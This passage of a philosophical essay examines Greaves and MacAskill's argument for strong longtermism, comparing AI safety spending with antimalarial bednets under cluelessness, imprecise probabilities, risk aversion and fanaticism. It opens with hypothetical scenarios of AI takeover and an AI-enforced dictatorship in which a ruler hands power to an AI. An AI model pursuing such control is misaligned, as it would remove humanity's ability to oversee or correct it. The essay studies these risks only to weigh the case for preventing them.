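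In the second, an authoritarian country develops superintelligence well before anyone else and uses it to dominate the world. AI police put down rebellions, and an army of AIs has no officers who might stage a coup. Before he dies, the ruler hands power to an AI that shares his goals. Either regime could last as long as civilisation does, because software doesn't age and can copy itself indefinitely.

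Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how much good AI safety work does per dollar. In the 2019 version of their paper, they asked the reader to suppose that $1 billion would cut the risk by 0.001%. The later version reaches the same number by multiplying two judgements, a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and 1% of cases averted.

A survey of 352 AI researchers published in 2018 provides some support for the first judgement. Their median estimate of the existential risk from human-level AI was 5%, and using that instead of 0.1% would make AI safety fifty times as cost-effective. The second judgement has no comparable support, but it could be badly wrong without changing the result on the restricted estimate. AI safety would still do ten times as much good as bednets if $1 billion averted one catastrophe in 40,000 instead of one in 100.

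This margin disappears if the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, because humanity can then expect only about 50 billion more lives. In that case, $100 spent on AI safety saves about 0.05 lives. That is twice as many as bednets save, but the benefit ratio requires many times as many. With the researchers' 5% estimate of AI risk instead of 0.1%, the figure rises to 2.5 lives, a hundred times as many as bednets. People who expect the danger to continue therefore need a higher estimate of AI risk, or of how much the money can reduce it, to meet the ratio.

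The same judgements explain most of the gap between Greaves and MacAskill's optimism and the thresholds that Tarsney finds for a civilisation confined to Earth. On their figures, $1 million cuts the risk by 1 in 100 million, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's value for p. Putting their number into his formula raises the threshold for r from one event in 83 million years to one in about 170 years. Tarsney describes his own value as almost certainly far too pessimistic. They therefore disagree mainly about how much the money reduces the risk, and less about how quickly the effect fades.

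### If more people start working on it

Greaves and MacAskill call neglectedness "crucial" to their argument. They note that in 2020 Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with a key focus on the safety and governance of superintelligence, and that it spent under $30 million a year on it. They are not sure the thesis would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its output on the best projects for the far future.

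If each doubling of the budget buys the same further gain, as in Greaves and Tarsney's example, the value of an extra $100 falls in proportion to total spending. Even if we treat $30 million a year as the whole field's budget in 2020, which is too low, spending would have to grow 4,000-fold, to $120 billion a year, before AI safety was no better than bednets on the restricted estimate of 100 lives. If the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, and we keep the 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe, the estimate is 0.05 lives and spending would only have to double. The field's growth since 2020 therefore matters little to the comparison with bednets on the first estimate, but a great deal on the second.

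### If extra lives don't count

The estimates for asteroids and pandemics assume that it is good for more happy people to exist. Many people believe that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, a view Katie Steele discusses in her chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. This view fits with person-affecting views, on which an outcome can only be worse if it is worse for someone. On those views, extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but the people who never came to exist would not be worse off. Greaves and MacAskill concede that the far-future benefits of preventing extinction may exceed the benefits of the best near-term projects only on controversial views about population.

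This is why the AI scenarios matter so much to their argument. A superintelligence that took over might settle other star systems and create a huge workforce of AIs, whose lives would matter morally if they were conscious. A dictator might want as many human followers as possible. In both cases a very large population would exist whatever we do, but we might affect how well its members live. One can care about that without thinking that more lives are better. The same reply works for pessimists who expect the future to contain more suffering than happiness, since they still have reason to improve the future even if they have none to prolong it.

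Not all person-affecting views allow this. On "narrow" versions, outcomes with different people cannot be compared, and an AI takeover would change who exists. Greaves and MacAskill reject these versions as implausible because they leave far too many outcomes incomparable. "Wide" versions match each member of the smaller population with a member of the larger one and compare how well off they are, so they tend to rank outcomes in such cases as total utilitarianism does.

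However, the figure of 100 lives per $100 doesn't carry over unchanged, because it covers every kind of AI catastrophe, including those that leave hardly anyone alive. If only a tenth of the catastrophes averted would have left a large population living badly, someone with a wide person-affecting view might put the benefit at about 10 lives per $100. This is still 400 times what bednets achieve, but it depends on the same two judgements and a third about what a catastrophe would look like.

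### Progress, climate and world government

In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill gave three more examples, including climate change, which could permanently slow economic growth, reduce the population the Earth can support, or destroy species and coral reefs for good. But they said it was unclear whether the harm would last or would mainly be a costly but temporary period of adaptation, and they did not estimate how much good a donation would do.

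Greaves and MacAskill estimated the value of improving a future world government. Such a government might last indefinitely, since it would have no rival states and could use surveillance and AI-controlled armies to prevent revolts. Shivani could help give it a better constitution by funding research on political institutions. Greaves and MacAskill supposed a 1% chance that a world government would form in the next century, that $1 billion would make the average life under it 0.1% better, and that this improvement had a 0.1% chance of lasting until the end of civilisation. With 10¹⁵ future people, Shivani's $10,000 would do as much good as saving 100 lives, compared with about three through bednets. On the 2021 version's restricted estimate of future population, it would be worth 10 lives, four times as many as bednets. The 2021 version mentions the risk of a totalitarian world government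 only in a footnote.

The third example was advancing progress. If we reach every future level of progress a year early, everyone who lives while things are still improving will be slightly better off. Ord works out what this is worth in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter of the 2025 volume. If humanity's end date is fixed, for instance by the Sun, we skip a year at today's level and gain a year at the final level, so the benefit is the difference between them. But if progress also brings the end forward by a year, perhaps because a dangerous technology arrives sooner, we lose a year at today's level and gain nothing. Greaves and MacAskill had noted this problem in a 2019 footnote.

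Even if the date of humanity's end is fixed, the benefit of advancing progress doesn't grow with the length of humanity's future, whereas the benefit of preventing extinction does. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord finds that for a species that could last a million years, advancing progress by a year is worth roughly as much as raising the chance of surviving the near future by one in a million. He thinks raising the chance of survival by that much is much more achievable, since advancing progress by a year might take about a year's work from everyone alive. He allows that a faster society might skip some of the risk it would otherwise face, which could make an advance worthwhile even if it also brings the end forward. He recommends either learning more about how progress is connected to extinction or trying to advance some kinds of progress relative to others.

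Smaller disasters might also have permanent effects. In a summary of their chapter of the volume, collected in Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025), Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden point out that a catastrophe that kills 10% of people now will also reduce the number of future lives by 10% if the population never makes up the loss. Preventing it would then be worth a tenth as much as preventing extinction, and could be the better use of money if it were more than ten times as easy. Most of the population models they examine do not guarantee a recovery. This weakens the case for putting extinction prevention first, but it adds to the ways money spent now might change the far future.

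### Research and saving

Greaves and MacAskill argue that even if nobody can yet show that any particular project for the far future does more good than distributing antimalarial bednets, society could still do more good by funding research into which projects work, as long as later governments and donors act on the results. Society could also put money into a public fund that pays out when a good enough opportunity appears.

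The obvious danger of saving is that a later government misuses the fund. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that even a 90% chance of this over a century amounts to a risk of only about 2% a year, while risky investments such as shares and housing earned around 7% a year in real terms between 1870 and 2015. They expect lower returns in future, but still well above 2%. They cite the precedent of Benjamin Franklin, who invested £1,000 for each of the cities of Boston and Philadelphia in 1790. By 1990 Boston's gift had grown to almost $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million. This is decent evidence that a fund can survive for two centuries, but it is little evidence about whether the trustees would recognise an action that improves the next million years.

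Greaves and MacAskill conclude that anyone who rejects the thesis because the far future is too hard to influence must believe that every option society has today makes a negligible difference to the far future, and that it is nearly certain no better option will ever arise or be found through research. This overstates what a critic must believe, because the benefit ratio is a comparison, and a project's effects can be far from negligible without being many times larger than those of bednets. On the 0.1% figure, this is true of AI safety if the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century. Research and saving would make up the shortfall only if they had a good enough chance of leading to a project several times better than AI safety would be in that case.

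## Can the argument rely on expected value when so little is known?

The most obvious objection to strong longtermism is that nobody knows what the world will be like in a thousand years. The beings alive then may be very unlike humans, and what is good for them may have little to do with what is good for us. Greaves and MacAskill agree that nobody knows, but their thesis is about ex ante value, so it only requires a judgement about which option is better on the evidence available now. People use expected value when they don't know what will happen. For example, an insurer can set a sensible premium without knowing whose house will burn down.

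The insurer can use records of past fires, though, and there are no such records of civilisations that did or did not fund AI safety research. So even if ignorance is no objection in itself, one can doubt that anyone has probabilities good enough to calculate with, or that multiplying them by enormous values is the right way to choose.

### Effects that cancel out and effects that don't

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, retells the story of Johann Kühberger, a church musician in Passau who said that as a boy he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Even a trip to the shops can matter as much, since it can affect who is born centuries later. James Lenman argued in 2000 that we are therefore clueless about which actions have the best consequences.

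Greaves replied in 2016 that the unforeseeable effects of an act like saving a drowning boy plausibly cancel out in expectation. The boy might grow up to be a tyrant or to stop one, but a rescuer who knows nothing about him has no reason to think either more likely, so the reason to save him is still that he would otherwise die.

This reply fails where there are reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them, a problem called complex cluelessness. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, points out that we know enough about such effects to think they are unlikely to cancel neatly and probably matter more than the effects we can assess. Bednets are the usual example. When fewer children die, the population may grow, or parents may have fewer children, and studies disagree about which effect is larger. A larger population may strain the environment more, but it may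 also produce more inventors. Any of these changes could slightly raise or lower the chance of human extinction.

Mogensen applies these doubts to a comparison between the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, and Make-A-Wish, which spends about $7,500 on each treat for a seriously ill child. The same sum spent on bednets saves about two lives. But if 10²⁴ people are still to come, a rise in extinction risk of 2 × 10⁻²⁴ would cancel that gain in expectation, and nobody can say whether bednets change the risk by that much, or in which direction.

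On this view, evidence this mixed does not justify any exact probability. Mogensen represents a rational person's beliefs by a set of probability assignments, each of which fits the evidence, and adds the maximality rule, under which a person should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every assignment in the set. If even one assignment favours Make-A-Wish while others favour bednets, someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer either.

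Mogensen's argument does not defend near-term charity. He accepts that on any reasonable assignment of probabilities, nearly all the difference in expected value between two options comes from the long run. He also expects projects aimed at the far future to do badly under the maximality rule, because there is so little evidence that they work. Hardly anyone before the Enlightenment thought of deliberately steering civilisation over the long run, so such efforts have almost no track record. He admits that he cannot prove that a rational person's probabilities must be this spread out, and his case rests largely on intuition. He is inclined to think that effective altruists have their priorities right.

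Lewis instead understands complex cluelessness as having fragile credences, which are best guesses that might change a lot with more evidence or thought. On this view, Shivani still has a best guess to act on, but she also has a strong reason to fund research first.

### How low would the probabilities have to be?

Greaves and MacAskill think that AI safety differs from the shopping trip because its funders are trying to make AI safer, and it would be too pessimistic to insist that they are no more likely to succeed than to make things worse. They have some sympathy, however, with the complaint that their argument does little more than report their own subjective probabilities. They answer with an example of what someone would have to believe for AI safety to lose to bednets:

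- The expected number of future beings is only 10¹⁴.
- The chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%.
- Spending $1 billion carefully removes 0.001% of that risk.

The spending then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, this saves an expected 10,000 lives, or 0.001 lives per $100. Bednets save 25 times as many lives for the same money. Greaves and MacAskill call this combination of beliefs unreasonable, but acknowledge that this is contentious.

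Greaves and MacAskill have better support for calling some of these beliefs unreasonable than others. Raising the number of future beings to their low estimate of 10¹⁸, and changing nothing else, gives 10 lives per $100, which is 400 times what bednets achieve. The 0.001% chance of catastrophe is 5,000 times lower than the median answer in the survey of AI researchers. That is some evidence against it, but not very strong evidence, because the researchers were guessing about an unprecedented event. They have only their own judgement against the third belief.

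Their example is also more extreme than it needs to be. With 10¹⁴ future beings and their own 0.1% chance of catastrophe, AI safety only matches bednets in expected value if $1 billion reduces that chance by one part in 400,000. That estimate is very pessimistic about a billion dollars of research, but it is harder to call irrational than the one in their example.

A more serious difficulty is that the money might do harm. Safety research could make companies confident enough to deploy dangerous systems sooner. Suppose that $1 billion either averts 1% of AI catastrophes or causes that many more. On the restricted estimate, if the chance of helping is 60%, the work saves an expected 20 lives per $100. If the chance is 45%, it causes an expected 10 deaths. Someone who can only place the probability between 45% and 60% has no reason, under the maximality rule, to prefer AI safety to wasting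 the money. The charge of excessive pessimism does not apply to this person, because they are only saying they can't rule out that the work is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

Large future populations make up for small probabilities, but they don't help when we are unsure whether the effect is good or bad, because they increase the possible harm as well as the possible benefit. On the low estimate, the range runs from 100,000 lives lost to 200,000 saved.

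Greaves and MacAskill take no position on whether rational people may or must have imprecise probabilities. They doubt that any reasonable set of probability assignments includes one on which AI safety spending saves only 0.001 expected lives per $100, though they are more confident that 0.001 would be unreasonable as a best guess. If a reasonable set does include such assignments for every project, they accept that the thesis is at least not determinately true.

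If we are unsure whether AI safety work helps or harms the far future, the set includes an assignment on which it does harm. On that assignment, some project that discourages or redirects the work might do a great deal of good for the far future. The thesis could then be true on every assignment in the set, with a different option near-best on each. If we count a claim as true whenever it is true on all of them, strong longtermism would be true but would not help Shivani choose.

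One could resist all this by denying that imprecise probabilities are rational. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person always has exact ones, and Mogensen considers Elga's main example a real problem for the maximality rule. Someone offers you two bets on whether it will rain. Bet A pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and bet B does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Yet if your probabilities for rain range from 30% to 70%, each bet has a negative expected value on some probability in that range, so the rule lets you turn down both, one after the other. A defender of the rule can reply that each refusal is rational and only the pair is foolish, but this reply is not very satisfying. Even if Elga is right, his argument shows only that Shivani ought to have an exact probability, not whether it should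 be 45% or 60%.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The discussion so far assumes that Shivani can at least list what might happen. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages. They might have backed efforts to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, and would never have considered making the scientific and industrial revolutions happen sooner. We may be overlooking something equally important.

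Greaves and MacAskill don't think that failing to think of some possibilities calls for a different kind of decision theory. They treat it like lacking any other information, which may lead to a bad result without making the choice irrational. One can also add a catch-all to the calculation for everything one hasn't thought of. If there are better options that nobody has noticed, they would help the thesis, since Greaves and MacAskill need only a lower bound on how much good we could do for the far future.

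That last reply works for unknown options, but not for unknown consequences of known options. The medieval longtermists overlooked science, and the violence they might have paid for may also have been worse than doing nothing, for reasons they could not have seen. A lower bound on the value of AI safety work has to allow for such consequences.

The catch-all also needs a value. Suppose the possibilities Shivani has thought of have a combined probability of 50%, and AI safety saves an average of 100 lives per $100 if one of them comes about. They then contribute 50 lives to the expected value. If the average for everything else could be anywhere from 200 lives lost to 200 saved, the total is between 50 lost and 150 saved. Setting the unknown part to zero would give a clear answer, but she would need a reason to think the unknown benefits and harms balance.

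Anthony DiGiovanni has developed this worry in a series of forum posts. *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025) argues that we should sometimes refuse to say which of two outcomes is more likely. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) applies this to a version of expected value that includes possibilities we can't conceive of. DiGiovanni argues that we can't compare strategies on this measure, and that we can't trust our intuitions to have allowed for the unknown factors precisely enough. An experienced doctor can trust their intuition about a familiar illness without a full list of possibilities, but the doctor has seen how earlier patients fared. A later post, *Cluelessness*, breaks the argument into three premises so that critics can say which one they reject.

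It is hard to say how well someone must understand a decision before they can act on a best guess, and a critic can fairly ask why every attempt to do good impartially should fall short of that standard. If the objection to relying on expected value works, it still doesn't support choosing bednets over AI safety, since bednets have unknown long-run consequences too. That choice would need a further principle, for example that we may disregard effects whose value we can't even roughly estimate. Defenders of such a principle would have to explain why it is acceptable to ignore what may be the most important effects of an action.

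### Averse to what?

Even someone with exact probabilities might not want to maximise expected value. Many people will give up some expected value to avoid a bad outcome. This preference seems at first to favour bednets, because $10,000 will probably save two or three people if spent on bednets but will almost certainly change nothing if spent on AI safety.

That reasoning is about the risk that Shivani herself makes no difference. If she cares about how the world goes, she should worry about the catastrophe itself, and paying to make it less likely is a kind of insurance. Greaves and MacAskill therefore think that risk aversion, properly understood, strengthens their case.

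Greaves and MacAskill make a similar reply about ambiguity aversion, the preference for gambles whose probabilities are known. Daniel Ellsberg's classic example has one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they are betting on. But suppose you will already receive $100 if a ball drawn from the second urn is red, and you can add a bet on black from either urn. Betting on black from the second urn guarantees you $100, so it removes all the ambiguity from your overall position, even though it is the more ambiguous bet by itself. Similarly, a pandemic preparedness project may have a very uncertain benefit without making humanity's prospects more uncertain. Published estimates of near-term extinction risk already range from around 1% to 50%, and they see no reason to think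 that preparing for pandemics would widen that range.

Greaves and MacAskill add that ambiguity aversion is irrational anyway, though they cite philosophers who defend it. Mogensen, by contrast, thinks that permitting some ambiguity aversion is a point in favour of the maximality rule.

Extinction may not be the worst thing that could happen, however, so caring about the state of the world does not settle the matter. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2024) reruns the longtermist argument with a decision theory that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The motivation is that most people think it permissible to prefer a certain 30 units of some good to a 50% chance of 100, despite the gamble's higher expected value.

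One way to allow for this is to square the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. The gamble is then worth 0.5² × 100, or 25 units, which is less than 30. With more than two outcomes, one starts with the value of the worst and adds the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction, which we value at 0. If humanity survives, there is a 55% chance of a long happy future worth 100 and a 45% chance of a long miserable one worth −100. Cutting the risk of extinction to 19% makes both futures slightly more likely:

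| Risk of extinction | Expected value | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.0 | −39.7 |
| 19% | 8.1 | −39.8 |

Preventing extinction is good by expected value but slightly bad by the risk-averse measure, which gives more weight to the added chance of misery than to the added chance of happiness. The risk-averse result depends heavily on how likely misery is. If the chance of a miserable future were 30% instead of 45%, the same measure would favour cutting the risk of extinction.

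So risk aversion supports preventing extinction only for someone who thinks terrible futures are unlikely or not much worse than extinction. Pettigrew's argument is a stronger objection to preventing extinction than to strong longtermism, because effects on the far future still determine which option is best. A risk-averse person, like a pessimist about the future, can still work to make miserable futures less likely.

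### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option. But if you take it, you will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. Greaves and MacAskill, who give this example, say it seems at least permissible to save the thousand. They regard fanaticism, the willingness to take such gambles however small the chance, as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

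But it is very hard to reject fanaticism without accepting something that seems worse. Greaves and MacAskill rely on work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who consider a sequence of gambles that starts with a certain, modest benefit. Each later gamble offers a much better prize and a very slightly lower chance of winning it. The Global Priorities Institute's summary of Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* gives numbers for a similar series of trades. You start with one unit of value for certain. Almost anyone would accept the first trade, which multiplies the prize by ten billion and lowers your chance of getting it to 99.99999%. But if every later trade has the same terms, then after about 276 million of them your chance of getting anything is one in a trillion.

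If each gamble is better than the one before, and "better than" carries over from one step to the next, then the last gamble is better than the certain benefit. This conclusion is called fanaticism. One way to avoid it is to deny that "better than" carries over, so that a series of improvements can leave you worse off. Another is to hold that at some point in the sequence, no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in the probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity and show that it leads to extreme risk aversion in some cases.

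Timidity can also make our choices depend on things we can't affect. Suppose extra lives add less and less value as the total number of good lives grows, up to some ceiling. Whether a gamble on saving many lives is worthwhile then depends on how many happy beings already exist, including any in galaxies we will never reach. A forum version of the summary adds that people who reject fanaticism must sometimes make choices they know they would reject if they had more information. These implications are hard to accept, but so is letting a thousand people die for a one-in-a-trillion chance, and Greaves and MacAskill say that research on alternatives is too new to settle the question.

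Greaves and MacAskill also reply that the chances in their argument may not be small enough for the worry about fanaticism to apply. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. On their estimate, $1 billion spent on AI safety has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is ten times higher. Still, society would be giving up a great deal for that chance, because the same $1 billion would save about 250,000 people if spent on bednets, and the AI safety spending would almost certainly avert nothing.

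The reply also covers less of their argument than it seems to. Someone could reach the main estimate of 10²⁴ future beings by assigning a one-in-a-trillion probability to humanity filling the Milky Way. For that person, the chance that $1 billion both averts a catastrophe and secures that future is about 1 in 10¹⁷, far below any probability that would justify wearing a seat belt. Only the restricted estimate does not rely on such speculative futures.

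For a donor like Shivani, the chances are much smaller. Scaling down from $1 billion gives her $10,000 a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting the catastrophe. (In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill wrote "$10 billion" here, but that would make her chance 1 in 100 billion, and their result requires $1 billion.) The closest everyday comparison Greaves and MacAskill find is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they concede that people may wear one for other reasons. They allow that the probabilities may be too small for an individual to act on even if they are large enough for a society. But they are inclined to trust our intuitions about society and to distrust our intuitions about very low probabilities, which psychologists have found to be unreliable.

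It would be odd if the answer depended on who is paying. A hundred thousand donors like Shivani together have $1 billion and, on these figures, the same 1 in 100,000 chance as a government with that budget. If each donor refuses because her own chance is too small, together they turn down something that would have been worth doing had one institution made the decision. This is a good reason for Shivani not to dismiss her gift merely because it is small. But it does not show that the $1 billion is worth spending, and anyone who thinks a 1 in 100,000 chance is too small to justify giving up 250,000 lives can reject both the government's spending and Shivani's gift for that reason.
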